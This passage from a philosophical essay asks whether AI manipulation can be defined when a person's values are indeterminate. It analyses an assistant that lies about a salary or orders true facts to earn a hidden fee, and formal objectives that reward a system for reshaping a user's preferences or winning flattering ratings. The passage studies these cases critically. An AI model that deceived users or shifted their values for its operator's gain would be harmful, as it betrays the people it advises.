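The random recommender also shifted the simulated users' preferences. These stayed fairly spread out, but drifted towards the region opposite the one the other systems pushed them towards. A random selection still depends on what people have made, so if most videos are about celebrities, a random feed will mostly be about celebrities too.

Dana would have faced other influences without the assistant. Her parents would have invited her to lunch, the company's recruiter would have phoned, and she would have seen advertisements for the city abroad. Suppose these would have left the weight she gives to her career at 0.48, or at 0.58 if a former colleague had also visited and described his life abroad. Now suppose she talks to the assistant instead and ends up at 0.58. Under this baseline, the assistant moved her by 0.1 if the colleague would not have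 visited, but not at all if he would have. Yet whether he would have visited seems irrelevant to whether the assistant manipulated her.

The baseline has more trouble when another manipulator would have stepped in. Suppose that if this assistant had said nothing, Dana would have asked a second one, which earns its operator the same fee and would have told her the same things. Then the first assistant makes no difference to what she wants, so by this baseline it hasn't manipulated her. Nor would the second have manipulated her if she had asked it instead and the first would have replaced it.

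It would be circular to instead compare Dana with how she would have been if nobody had manipulated her. To make that comparison, we would need to know which of the recruiter's and her parents' influences are manipulative, and we wanted to use the baseline to find that out.

Perhaps what Dana would have wanted without the assistant can matter even if it would have been neither wise nor free of other influences. If someone swaps the winning ball in a lottery, the players can complain, even though no number deserved to win. Dana might likewise complain that the assistant replaced chance with its operator's interests. This is probably the best defence of the no-influence baseline, but her complaint would be about the rigging. An official who drops the balls and has to restart the draw may also change the winner, but hasn't cheated. Comparing Dana with how she would have been without the assistant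 shows whether it made a difference, which we may need to know before holding it responsible. We still have to decide whether it did so by manipulating her.

### If she had thought for longer

Byrnes also considers idealised reflection as a baseline. A system would manipulate someone by pushing her away from what she would conclude with infinite time in good circumstances, and counsel her by pushing her towards it. The system could discuss the history of philosophy with her without manipulating her, since a person who had thought for that long would presumably know some. It also couldn't excuse manipulating her by saying that another manipulator would have influenced her anyway.

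The best-known version in AI safety is coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 as a goal for a very powerful AI. The AI would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were more the people we wished we were, and had grown up further together. It would act on the result only where "the extrapolation converges rather than diverges". We can apply the same idea to one person to get a baseline for manipulation. One reader of Byrnes's post agreed that this would distinguish help from manipulation if people had coherent extrapolations. But he doubted that they do, because he thinks people are bundles of contradictory desires.

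Armstrong doesn't trust even his own extrapolated volition. In *Mahatma Armstrong: CEVed to death*, he imagines deciding to become a little more altruistic. The new Armstrong wants to be more altruistic still, and later versions extend their concern to animals, then to all living things, and finally to everything that exists. The last Armstrong sets out to destroy all life because he is so upset that animals eat one another and damage valuable rocks. Each Armstrong approves of the next change, but the first would be horrified by the final result. Armstrong claims only that this could happen.

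One could stop the process earlier, but someone would have to choose when. Another option is to continue until the person's values stop changing. Armstrong objects that this selects for values that resist change, which may have little to do with the ones she started with. A closed-minded person would pass this test as easily as a wise one. Byrnes raises a related worry that infinite time might drive a person mad.

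Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) examines the view that what is valuable for someone is whatever an idealised version of her would value. He argues that a person has many possible idealised versions, that they may disagree, and that nothing obviously makes one of them the authority. An idealised self might also become so alien that we would wonder why we should defer to it.

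Whoever designs the process has to choose between these versions. One designer might let Dana read everything about life in both places, while another might let her live a simulated year in each. If she lived abroad first, she would experience life near her parents as someone who had been away. A designer who erased her memory between the two years would have to give her another way to compare them. Dana could choose the conditions herself, but her preferences about how to reflect may be as unsettled as her preferences about moving.

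### How one person can reach several endpoints

Readers of Byrnes's post discussed an AI that could give someone many experiences, each of which would change how much she cared about cats compared with dogs. Later experiences have less effect, so the order matters. The same thing could happen to Dana. Suppose her ideal reflection consists of four vivid and accurate experiences. Two increase the weight she gives to her career (C), and two increase the weight she gives to her parents (P). Whichever comes first moves the weight by 0.08, and the next three move it by 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01. If she starts at 0.5, there are six possible orders:

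| Order | Final weight on career | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| C, C, P, P | 0.59 | moving |
| C, P, C, P | 0.55 | moving |
| C, P, P, C | 0.53 | staying |
| P, C, C, P | 0.47 | staying |
| P, C, P, C | 0.45 | staying |
| P, P, C, C | 0.41 | staying |

Every version of Dana in the table has had the same four experiences and knows the same facts. None has made a mistake about them, yet two would move and four would stay.

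This assumes that reflection starts from 0.5, which is only her working weight. Any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is equally admissible as a starting point. If we settle on the order C, P, P, C, which adds 0.03, her final weight could be anything from 0.43 to 0.63. If we allow every order, it could be anything from 0.31 to 0.69, a wider range than she started with, so reflection leaves her values less settled than before.

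Reflection could instead bring the starting points together. Suppose each step takes Dana halfway from her current weight to 0.7. Starting weights of 0.4 and 0.6 become 0.55 and 0.65, then 0.625 and 0.675, and both approach 0.7. Any other starting weight would too, so we need to know where the 0.7 comes from. It might come from a fact about Dana, such as that she would discover how much her work means to her. In that case her values were unknown rather than indeterminate. If the 0.7 comes only from how someone designed the process, the designer has chosen her weight for her.

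So idealised reflection could show that some people whose values seem indeterminate really have a ranking. That can't be true of Dana in the relocation example, because we stipulated that nothing about her settles the choice, including what she would conclude if she thought for longer.

One of Byrnes's readers proposed aggregating over all the paths that a person's values might legitimately take. The average of Dana's six final weights is 0.5, which favours staying. But it might seem natural to count only the orders that begin with her career, since the conversation began with a job offer, and their average is about 0.557, which favours moving. The reader says that a person's own values should determine which paths count, but Dana's may not determine this either.

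Carlsmith concludes that at some point a person has to decide what to value, because reflection won't always find an answer that already exists. If so, Dana's conversation with the assistant may be part of how she decides, and there is no ideal verdict to compare her decision with.

### Where the endpoints agree

Reflection can still provide a baseline where all its possible endpoints agree. Every possible final weight for Dana is between 0.31 and 0.69. If the job abroad scored only 5 for career, she would need a weight above 0.75 to prefer it, so every idealised Dana would stay. An assistant that talked her into taking that job would have led her to a choice that no idealised Dana would make.

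We can also apply the test for determinate distortion to her endpoints instead of her admissible completions. It still detects a move from 0.5 to 0.9, which takes her further from every endpoint. But it detects less than before, because a move from 0.5 to 0.75 takes her further from every weight between 0.4 and 0.6 and yet closer to an endpoint of 0.69. If we allow more ways of reflecting, an influencer can do more without taking her further from the endpoints of all of them.

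Idealised Danas could also agree about things other than the weight. All of them, including those who would move, might object to an adviser with a hidden fee. They would then be agreeing about how the assistant treated Dana, and she could probably work that out without infinite time.

### Applying both baselines to Dana's conversation

| Baseline | Variant 1: a lie about the salary | Variant 2: true statements arranged for a fee | Variant 3: the same text from an indifferent assistant |
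|---|---|---|---|
| What Dana would have valued if the assistant had done nothing | not manipulation, unless the lie also changed her values | manipulation if it changed her values | same as variant 2 |
| What she would conclude after idealised reflection | manipulation | no fact, unless it took her away from every endpoint | same as variant 2 |

The no-influence baseline doesn't rule out the lie, because the lie changes what Dana believes, and perhaps her plan, but need not change how much she values her career. If we compared her beliefs as well, telling her the true salary would also count as manipulation whenever she would not otherwise have known it. Harms's formula can probably detect the lie through its other term, loss of power, because acting on a false figure makes Dana less likely to get what she values. Idealised reflection rules out the lie more easily. Every fully informed Dana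 knows what the job pays, so the lie leaves her beliefs further from all of theirs, even though some of them would also move.

Neither baseline can distinguish variant 2 from variant 3. Dana reads the same text in both, so she ends up with the same values. What she would have wanted without the assistant and everything she could conclude on reflection are also the same. Any measure of how far her values are from either baseline therefore gives the same result in both variants.

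We could ask what Dana would have wanted if the operator had earned no fee. In variant 2, the assistant would probably have mentioned her father's age sooner, and she might have stayed. In variant 3, there is no fee to remove. This comparison can distinguish the two conversations, but only because it changes the assistant's reason for choosing the text. If the assistant in variant 2 would have produced the same text without the fee, the comparison shows no difference.

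## Can the person's own verdict, before or after the change, decide?

Both of the baselines above compare Dana with someone she might have become. A simpler test would be to ask Dana herself. If she approves of how the assistant changed her, perhaps it did not manipulate her, whatever other versions of her would think. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a similar test in their book *Nudge* (2008), and economists, lawyers and philosophers have since argued about it.

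### Better off by whose judgement?

An employer that enrols its staff in a pension plan unless they opt out is nudging them. Thaler and Sunstein call anyone who designs such a choice a choice architect, and say nudges should make people "better off, as judged by themselves". This tests whether a nudge benefits someone, not whether it manipulates her. The nurse who flirts with a patient to get him to take his heart medicine may well leave him better off by his own judgement. Still, if the test worked, it could show whether an influence had led someone away from what she values.

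The economist Robert Sugden, in *'Better off, as judged by themselves'* (2017), argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of their test. On one reading, the judgement that counts is one the person already holds but fails to live up to, as when a smoker wants to quit. Sugden thinks this reading makes sense but covers too few cases to justify most nudges. On the other, it is the judgement she would make with full information and no errors of reasoning. This reading covers many more cases, but it assumes that everyone has stable preferences underneath their errors, which he considers psychologically groundless.

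Sunstein, in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017), answered an earlier version of this objection by dividing nudges into three categories. In the first, people already have a clear preference and the nudge helps them satisfy it. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medicine but forgets, so his doctor texts him reminders. In the second, people know that they lack self-control. Ted wishes he could stop smoking, and the pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets finally get him to quit.

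The third category includes people who have no preference until a nudge produces one. Thomas is seriously ill and doesn't know whether to have an operation. His doctor advises him to have it, stressing how much he could lose if he doesn't, and he agrees. In a parallel world, the doctor advises him against it, stressing how much he could lose if he has it, and he agrees. Each Thomas thinks he has made the right choice. Sunstein concedes that in such cases the test "may not lead to a unique solution".

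Sunstein adds that the test still rules out some nudges. Gretchen's employer moves the salads to the front of the cafeteria, and she starts choosing salad. If she disliked it, the nudge would fail the test. To decide among the nudges that pass, he would look directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people choose when they have to choose actively.

Dana belongs in the third category. The test rules out persuading her to take a job she would come to hate, but it allows the assistant to persuade her either to move or to stay, as long as she is content afterwards. Sunstein's suggestion of looking at informed people does not help much. If 60 percent of informed people in her position stayed near their parents, we would learn how most people weigh the job against staying, but we already know from Dana's brother that people weigh them differently.

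Sugden replies that Thomas's judgement about what makes him better off depends on how the doctor presents the facts, so the doctor can't use that judgement to decide how to present them. This seems clearly right, and it applies to Dana's assistant as well, since her opinion of the move depends on whether she hears about her father's age before or after she looks at flats.

Sugden also doubts that Thomas will remain content. On his account, a nudge puts a person in a context that brings out one of several preferences he already has, rather than replacing one preference with another, and the next context may bring out a different one. Shortly before the operation, Thomas might read a medical website that stresses the risks, and wish he had refused. We would then have no single later verdict to consult. But some changes do last. Participants in the choice-blindness experiments still held their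 new political attitudes a week later. If Dana's new preference lasts, her verdict will be stable, but the conversation will still have produced it.

### Rules of thumb instead of true preferences

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (2022), agrees with Sugden that we should stop looking for hidden true preferences. If people make up many of their preferences as they choose, an economist who "purifies" those preferences is inventing a ranking rather than recovering one. Hausman thinks nudges don't need such a ranking. A cafeteria manager who puts fruit in front of the chocolate mousse needs to know only that fruit is healthier, that health is good for people, and that mousse has no other generally important benefit. These rules of thumb have exceptions, but they are good enough for a nudge because anyone who wants the mousse can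 still take it.

This is a sensible way to run a cafeteria, though it abandons the "as judged by themselves" test by treating someone's approval as only evidence that she is better off. But no similar rule of thumb covers Dana's choice. A good job is generally good for people, and so is living near a family they love. Whichever option she chooses, she gives up an important benefit of the other, so the last step of the argument for fruit has no equivalent in her case.

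Using rules of thumb also means judging an influence by its outcome rather than by how it works. Hausman points out that Thaler and Sunstein's broad definition of a nudge might cover slipping Valium into a rich uncle's dinner before asking him for a loan. Most people would object to the drugging even if the loan were prudent.

### Approval is cheap afterwards

Sunstein raises a worry about his own test by quoting the end of George Orwell's *1984*, where Winston Smith, after months of torture, loves Big Brother. If approval afterwards were enough to rule out manipulation, Winston's torturers would not have manipulated him. A brainwasher whose victim still had doubts would fail the test but one who removed those doubts would pass, and a test for manipulation should not be easier for better manipulators to pass.

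Later approval is weak evidence that an influence was acceptable, even without brainwashing. People tend to think well of choices they have already made, and Hausman suggests that those who accept a nudge might have been just as satisfied with the opposite choice. Disapproval is more informative, so the test can still catch some bad influences. If Dana moves, learns from her first payslip that the assistant lied about the salary, and wishes she had stayed, we have some reason to think the lie led her to choose badly.

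Hausman also distinguishes approving of the outcome from approving of the nudge. This distinction matters in variant 2, where the assistant arranges true statements to earn a fee. Dana might be happy abroad and still be angry when she learns about the fee. Her anger seems more relevant to whether the assistant manipulated her than her happiness does. But a skilful enough assistant could win her approval of its methods too, and she might then say that she needed a push and doesn't care who paid for it.

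### Approval may not exist beforehand

The natural remedy is to require approval before the change as well as after it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues report in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) that the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed such a test for nudges in 2022, because an illegitimate nudge might change how people judge it. Winston's torturers would fail this test, since he hated Big Brother before his arrest.

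Dana can't give this kind of approval, because moving is better under some admissible completions of her values and worse under others. If an influence must be acceptable under every completion, nobody may persuade her either way, including a friend who just describes his own years abroad. If it must be acceptable under only one, anybody may. If we asked her which she prefers, she might construct a preference because we asked.

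People with definite earlier preferences present a different problem. In another of Sunstein's examples, Jonathan likes talking on his phone while he drives. Vivid warnings change his mind, and he can no longer imagine why anyone would do it. Beforehand, he might have said that giving up these calls would make him worse off. If his earlier verdict decided the matter, the warnings would count as manipulation, even if they presented the danger accurately.

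### A model of values that an AI can change

Carroll, who also led the study of recommender systems described above, and his colleagues show how these choices affect an AI trained to help someone. They start from a standard model of decision-making, the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for how each action changes the state, and one reward function that scores what happens. In their extension, the person's reward function can change, and the AI can change it. They write the model as

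*M* = ⟨*S*, Θ, *A*, *T*, *R*_θ⟩.

Here *S* is the set of external states and *A* is the set of actions the AI can take. Each θ in Θ is a possible cognitive state of the person, which includes anything that affects how she evaluates things, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. *T* gives the probability of each next external state and cognitive state after an action. *R*_θ is the reward function she has when her cognitive state is θ. It also scores events that happen while she is in another cognitive state, just as a sober person can have opinions about what her friends should do when she is drunk.

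A policy is best according to θ if it gets the highest expected total from *R*_θ. Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best according to every θ the person could reach.

In their main example, an AI system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural state. He scores the two actions as follows:

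| Bob's cognitive state | Do nothing | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the system acts three times. It could do nothing throughout, in which case he never changes, or show him conspiracy theories every time. We can add up the scores according to Bob as he is at the start, as he is at each step, or as he is at the end:

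| Whose scores count | Do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Bob at each step | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob at the end | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |

The system should leave Bob alone if it uses his initial scores, but should turn him into a conspiracy theorist if it uses either of the other two sets. His final scores, the formal equivalent of approval afterwards, favour influencing him even if the system acts only once.

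Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that developers might give a system:

| Objective | How it scores a policy | Best policy for Bob | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | by the person's cognitive state at the start | do nothing | it can lock in her starting values |
| Real-time reward | by her cognitive state at each step | influence him | it rewards making her easier to please |
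| Final reward | by her cognitive state at the end | influence him | it rewards anything that wins her over by the end |
| Natural shifts | by the cognitive states she would have had if the AI had done nothing | do nothing | it can still reward influence that those states favour |
| Constrained real-time reward | as real-time reward, but her values must develop as they would have without the AI | do nothing | it rules out good influence too |
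| Myopic reward | by her current cognitive state, one step ahead | do nothing | it rewards influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | by one cognitive state that the designer considers correct | depends on which | the designer has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | by every cognitive state she could reach, each of which can veto a policy | do nothing | often only doing nothing survives |

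An example adapted from Derek Parfit shows that initial reward isn't safe, although Bob's case might suggest it is. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy and he will dislike it once he becomes one. A system that uses his initial scores pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. Natural shifts and myopic reward also lead the system to push him into poetry, because he would have kept his ambition if the system had done nothing. Under real-time reward, the system influences Bob but not Derek. Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid influencing either of them.

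Real-time reward also depends on comparing scores from different versions of the same person, which may not be meaningful. Suppose someone in one state gives 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced, and in another state gives 25 and 20. She prefers being left alone in both states. Leaving her alone for three steps earns 15, but influencing her twice and then leaving her alone earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, so the system influences her even though neither version of her wants it to. People could exaggerate their scores to prevent this, but then each version would have a reason to exaggerate more than the others.

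Developers often train chatbots on the ratings people give to responses after reading them. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the final reward objective, because a response can earn a good rating by flattering the reader or hiding information from her. The comparison is loose, since it treats everything that affects a rating as part of the reader's changing values.

### When every version of a person agrees

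ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight objectives. Its first condition, "unambiguous desirability", is that every version of the person the AI could bring about must consider its policy at least as good as doing nothing:

*EU*_θ(π) ≥ *EU*_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ,

where *EU*_θ(π) is the expected total that policy π gets from *R*_θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. The second condition is that no other policy that passes the first would be better by one version's scores and at least as good by all the others'. Carroll and colleagues describe the first condition as a generalisation of Pettigrew's test. It is stricter, because it also consults versions of the person who would never exist under the policy in question.

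This gives a veto to some odd versions of a person. If an AI could brainwash Dana into hating her parents, that version of her could block the AI from helping the actual Dana plan a visit home. Excluding her would require judging that she is not a legitimate version of Dana, and Carroll and colleagues designed the objective to avoid such judgements.

They illustrate the condition with Taylor, who can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. An AI can persuade Taylor to do either. The undecided Taylor would be equally happy with both, each persuaded Taylor prefers the career the AI recommended, and all three agree that staying undecided would be worst. The condition therefore allows the AI to persuade Taylor either way, which is reasonable if the AI is trying to help. But suppose a catering college pays the AI's operator for every new student. Persuading Taylor to become a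 cook still meets the condition, because every version of Taylor rates the options as before.

Dana's case is more complicated because the result depends on what she would do without the assistant. Suppose the conversation could leave the weight on her career anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. If she would otherwise have stayed, persuading her to move fails the test, since it makes her worse off as judged by every weight below about 0.545. Persuading her to stay also fails if she would otherwise have moved. The test therefore favors whichever choice she would have made anyway, simply because she would have made it.

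Suppose that without the assistant she would hesitate for a year, do her current job badly and quarrel with her parents. If this year scores 3 for career and 4 for closeness, it is worth 4 − *w* at a weight of *w*, which is at most 3.6. Moving is worth at least 4.4 and staying at least 5, so every version of Dana prefers both moving and staying to a year of hesitation. The assistant may then persuade her to do either, even if it chooses the one that earns its operator a fee.

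Carroll and colleagues give another example that casts doubt on all these objectives. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on her couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which gives her energy. When she is tired she doesn't want the nudges, but when she has energy she wants them, even for times when she will be tired. Her scores are the same as Bob's, with "nudge her" in place of "show him conspiracy theories". Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone and get Diana off the couch, but no rule that considers only their scores can give both answers.

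One could reply that the model leaves out whatever makes the two cases different. Carroll and colleagues accept this, but doubt that designers could identify and include everything relevant. For Bob and Diana, the missing facts are fairly easy to name. Conspiracy theories are usually false, and exercise is usually good for people, as we could infer from Hausman's rules of thumb. So we probably judge these cases by truth and health, not by Bob's and Diana's verdicts before and after. We can't judge Dana's case that way when everything she hears is true and no rule of thumb favours either choice.

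### Preferences about how to change

Bob's natural score of −100 measures how much he dislikes the conspiracy theories, but doesn't separately measure how much he would mind becoming someone who likes them. Meta-preferences might supply that information. Franklin and colleagues, who introduced them earlier as a way to settle conflicts between preferences, also use the term for preferences about how one's preferences should change. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model so that reward functions can also score changes from one reward function to another.

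The effect of such a preference depends on how we include it. Suppose Bob, in his natural state, subtracts 500 points for being turned into a conspiracy theorist. Over three steps, always showing him the theories now earns 100 − 500 = −400 in real-time reward, so the system leaves him alone. But over *H* steps, it earns 100*H* − 200 − 500, compared with 10*H* for doing nothing, so influencing him earns more when *H* is 8 or more. A system that optimizes over enough steps will therefore change Bob despite a one-off penalty. For his objection to prevent this, the system has to treat it as a limit on what it may do.

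Sunstein's second category is evidence that some people have definite meta-preferences. Ted, for example, wants to smoke but wishes he didn't want to. To find out how common this is, Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70 percent said they did. Sugden replied that this was a very weak test, because an issue in any area of life counted. He also noted that the question began by telling people that many others believe they have such a problem, which is itself a nudge. As a better test, he suggested looking at how many people use devices that restrict their own choices. According to a news report he cites, a British betting company with 2.7 million online users had a button that let them lock themselves out, and users locked about 3,000 accounts a week with it.

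That is roughly one user in 900 each week, but we can't infer from it how many gamblers wish they gambled less, because some who do might not trust the button or might expect to open an account elsewhere. But the dispute over the survey suggests that people's answers about their meta-preferences may depend on how someone asks, just as their answers about Communist reporters did.

Even a definite meta-preference may lack authority. Hausman describes a friend with borderline diabetes who eats two helpings of chocolate mousse at a party and regrets it the next morning. She identifies with the part of her that would have refused. But Hausman allows that she may be a repressed epicure who has not yet shaken off a strict upbringing. If so, her meta-preference would be a product of earlier influence, and we would have to ask whether that influence was legitimate.

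### What Dana's meta-preferences can settle

By stipulation, Dana's meta-preferences don't settle her choice either, so she has no determinate wish to become someone who puts family first or work first. But she may still have definite preferences about how she comes to rank family and work, just as someone with no view about where to live can have a view about who should help her decide. Dana might want to decide slowly, after talking to people who know her, and without guidance from anyone with a hidden financial interest.

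If Dana has the second preference before the conversation, we can use it as a baseline to distinguish variant 2 from variant 3. She would object to the assistant that earns a fee but not to the indifferent one, even though both give her the same text. She would also object to the lie in variant 1 if, like most people, she doesn't want anyone to change her mind by deceiving her. In variant 2, she doesn't know about the fee, so we need to ask what she would have said if someone had told her. That question has an answer if she firmly dislikes hidden interests.

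Other meta-preferences are less helpful. Dana may want to stay open to new experiences and also to remain loyal to the person she has been. If the assistant gets her to imagine a life abroad, she has reason to welcome the change under the first preference and to reject it under the second. There may be no fact about her that settles which preference matters more, in which case her meta-preferences also have several admissible completions.

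An assistant can also change what Dana thinks about being changed. Suppose it spends the first week telling her, truthfully, about people who made their best decisions because a salesman pushed them, and that most advisers have interests of their own. By the time it mentions flats, she no longer minds whether her advisers earn a fee. The rest of the conversation is then acceptable by her new meta-preferences.

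We could insist on her initial meta-preferences. This is easier to defend than insisting on her initial weighting of career and family, because she did have a definite objection to hidden fees, and the assistant moved her away from it. But it has the same drawback as initial reward. Someone who grew up in a closed sect may want never to let outsiders change her mind. If we always judge by her initial meta-preferences, an outsider who gives her honest evidence about the sect counts as manipulating her. We could ask how she would want her meta-preferences to change, but few people have any view about that, and an assistant could influence those views as well.

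Some people never had the relevant meta-preference. Dana's neighbour, for example, might have thought so little about advisers that nothing about him settles whether he would mind a hidden fee. A young child has no views about how her values should develop, but adults can still manipulate her. If the assistant in variant 2 also manipulates the neighbour, his objection can't be what makes it manipulation, because he doesn't have one.

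## Can manipulation be recognised from how the influence works, or from how people are entitled to be treated?

If the assistant in variant 2 would manipulate even Dana's neighbour, who has no view about hidden fees, that must be because of what the assistant does or why it does it. On several accounts, whether an influence is manipulative depends on whether it was hidden, insincere or careless. We could apparently find that out without knowing what the target values. If these accounts are correct, the first premise of the collapse argument is false.

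### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they call an influence hidden if the target isn't consciously aware of it and "couldn't easily become aware of" it. There is a fact about what Dana notices even if there is no fact about what she prefers.

Under the definition, whether the lie in variant 1 counts as hidden depends on how easily Dana could discover it. She knows that the assistant is telling her about the salary, but not that the figure is false. If she could find out by phoning the company, she could easily become aware of how the assistant is influencing her, so the lie would not count as hidden. But a lie doesn't seem less manipulative just because the victim could have checked it.

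In variant 2, the influence is hidden because Dana probably won't notice that hearing about her father's age so late has affected her, and she can't easily discover the fee. But the effect of the order is just as hidden in variant 3, so if hidden influence is enough for manipulation, the indifferent assistant manipulates her too. Susser and his colleagues can avoid this result. A fuller statement of their view, quoted in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, also requires the influencer to act intentionally and exploit the target's "decision-making vulnerabilities". Intention then separates the two variants. But to call something a vulnerability, we need some idea of how the person would decide without it. Any order of the facts would sway Dana, so we can't use any of them to find out what she would decide without the vulnerability.

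Hiddenness is also a poor test of manipulation in other cases. Nagging and guilt trips can be manipulative, but they are hard to miss, as the encyclopedia points out. The order of a textbook's chapters isn't manipulative, even though students rarely notice how it helps them learn.

Radim Bělohrad instead holds that a manipulator always hides his intentions, presenting himself as having different motives from his real ones. On this view, variant 2 is manipulation because the assistant appears to be helping Dana decide while it tries to get her to move. Variant 3 is not, because the assistant has no such aim to hide. Variant 1 also counts if the assistant lies to get her to move while appearing to inform her. These verdicts don't depend on what Dana values. But a teenager who nags his parents for a phone seems manipulative even though he hides nothing. Gregory Whitfield replies that a manipulator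 only needs to be able to deny his intentions plausibly, though it isn't clear that the teenager could do even that.

Suppose the operator changes variant 2 by telling Dana about the fee on the first screen and adding that the assistant would like her to move. The assistant still doesn't bring up her father's age until she has started looking at flats. By Bělohrad's test, it no longer manipulates her. Some people would accept this, since we expect estate agents to want a sale. Others would say that the assistant still manipulates her, even though she has been warned.

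### What the influencer considers faulty

On the subjective version of the trickery account, which Noggle defended in 1996, a manipulator tries to put someone into a state that the manipulator considers faulty. This version is easiest to test if we imagine that a human consultant wrote the assistant's text.

In variant 1, the consultant manipulates Dana because she knows the salary is false. In variant 2, the verdict depends on what the consultant believes. If she thinks anyone in Dana's position should consider her father's health early on, and she postpones mentioning it to earn the fee, she is drawing Dana's attention away from where she thinks it belongs. But if she thinks Dana has no ranking and no order of the facts is better than another, then on this account she isn't manipulating Dana, even though she postpones the topic for money. A consultant could therefore stop manipulating her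 clients simply by becoming convinced that their values were indeterminate. In variant 3, the consultant isn't trying to lead Dana anywhere, so she isn't manipulating her.

The baseline here is the consultant's idea of how Dana should think. Keith Dowding's conditions for persuasion in a democracy use a similar baseline. According to the encyclopedia, they forbid a speaker to appeal to reasons he doesn't accept or emotions he doesn't share. How much this rules out depends on what "accept" means. A doctor who hates running can surely tell a keen runner that an operation would let her run again, even though that reason wouldn't move him.

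Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, objects to the trickery account because some manipulators want their targets to think well. In one of his examples, a politician wins votes by giving good arguments for protecting the environment, which she doesn't care about. The voters who accept her arguments are reasoning as they should. Klenk also isn't sure that every case of trickery is manipulation. In another example, Kelly wants Bart to vote for the candidate whom the evidence supports, but Bart trusts only sources that favour the other one. So Kelly appeals to Bart's enthusiasm for donkeys, the symbol of the candidate's party. The trickery account calls this manipulation because Kelly considers the resulting belief badly founded.

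### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk's own proposal is that manipulation is negligent influence. A method of influence reveals reasons if it helps someone recognise her reasons and act on them. To avoid manipulating, an influencer must meet roughly two conditions:

- If his method had not revealed reasons for doing what he wants, he would have chosen a different one.
- The method he chooses does reveal reasons.

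Klenk compares manipulators to bullshitters, whom the philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes as people who don't care whether what they say is true. A manipulator need not want anyone to reason badly, or even realise that he is manipulating them.

The lie in variant 1 fails the second condition. In variant 2, the facts do reveal reasons, so whether the assistant is manipulating Dana depends on the first condition. It is manipulating her if it would have played her a catchy tune had tunes persuaded more customers to move. The verdict on variant 3 depends on why the assistant chose its text, which the example doesn't say. An assistant that doesn't mind what Dana chooses might still care about informing her, and would then have dropped any text that failed to do so. Or it might produce whatever text is easiest to produce, in which case it is as careless as the assistant that earns a fee.

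This account assumes a baseline, since it refers to Dana's reasons, but it assumes less than most accounts do. On every admissible completion of her values, she has some reason to take a better job and some reason to stay near her parents. A text can reveal both reasons even if there is no fact about which is stronger.

The weakness is that both conditions concern only reasons for doing what the influencer wants. Suppose the operator trains the assistant in variant 2 to use only true and relevant facts. If a fact had given Dana no reason to move, the assistant would have picked another. It then meets both conditions while still holding back her father's age. Klenk accepts that a marketer can put up a poster describing a medicine's real benefits without caring about the ends of everyone who passes. That seems fine for a marketer with a poster, but less so for an adviser Dana has consulted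 for weeks.

Klenk knows that people can manipulate with good reasons, as the politician in his example does. He imagines someone who can influence Mr Spock only through written proofs, and thinks it should still be possible to manipulate Spock. He adds the second condition to allow for this, but it is hard to see how it helps, because a proof meets that condition too.

We could require an adviser to give the reasons on both sides. If Dana's weighting of those reasons is indeterminate, there is no fact about exactly how much space each side deserves. But her father's age matters on every admissible weighting, so an adviser who left it out would clearly break the rule, while one who mentioned it late might or might not.

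### Operating a person like a machine

Cohen thinks that no single condition defines manipulation. In his 2025 book, he says we call an influence manipulative when it can aptly be described as operating someone like a mechanism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this description is more apt when the influencer intends to work on the target in this way, acts on her mind, exploits her psychological vulnerabilities, is not transparent, affects her in ways she doesn't want, or departs from what we would expect in the situation. An influence can have more or fewer of these features, and most of them come in degrees.

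The lie in variant 1 has several features of manipulation. Variant 2 has most of them, and variant 3 lacks at least the intention. So Cohen can say that the assistant with the fee is more manipulative than the indifferent one, without saying where manipulation begins. One feature, that the influence has an effect the person doesn't want, does depend on Dana's values. If they leave the choice open, there may be no fact about whether wanting to move is such an effect. The other features can still count, because no single feature is essential.

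Cohen's account also relies on a baseline, what we expect, and that baseline can shift. If everyone came to expect assistants to earn secret fees, the text in variant 2 would become a little less manipulative on this account. A high score also doesn't show that anything is wrong, because Cohen counts many harmless ways of putting people at ease as manipulation and denies that manipulation is typically bad.

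| Account | Variant 1: the lie | Variant 2: the fee | Variant 3: no interest | What it compares with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | yes, unless she could easily check | yes | yes, unless it also requires intention | what she can notice, and how she would decide without the vulnerability |
| Hidden intentions | yes, if the lie serves a hidden aim | yes | no | the motives the influencer presents |
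| Subjective trickery | yes | only if the influencer thinks the result faulty | no | the influencer's ideal for her |
| Carelessness | yes | yes, if it would have used methods that reveal no reasons | depends on whether it cares about informing her | her reasons, but not their ranking |
| Mechanism | to a high degree | to a high degree | to a lower degree | her wishes, and what is usual |

### Systems without clear intentions

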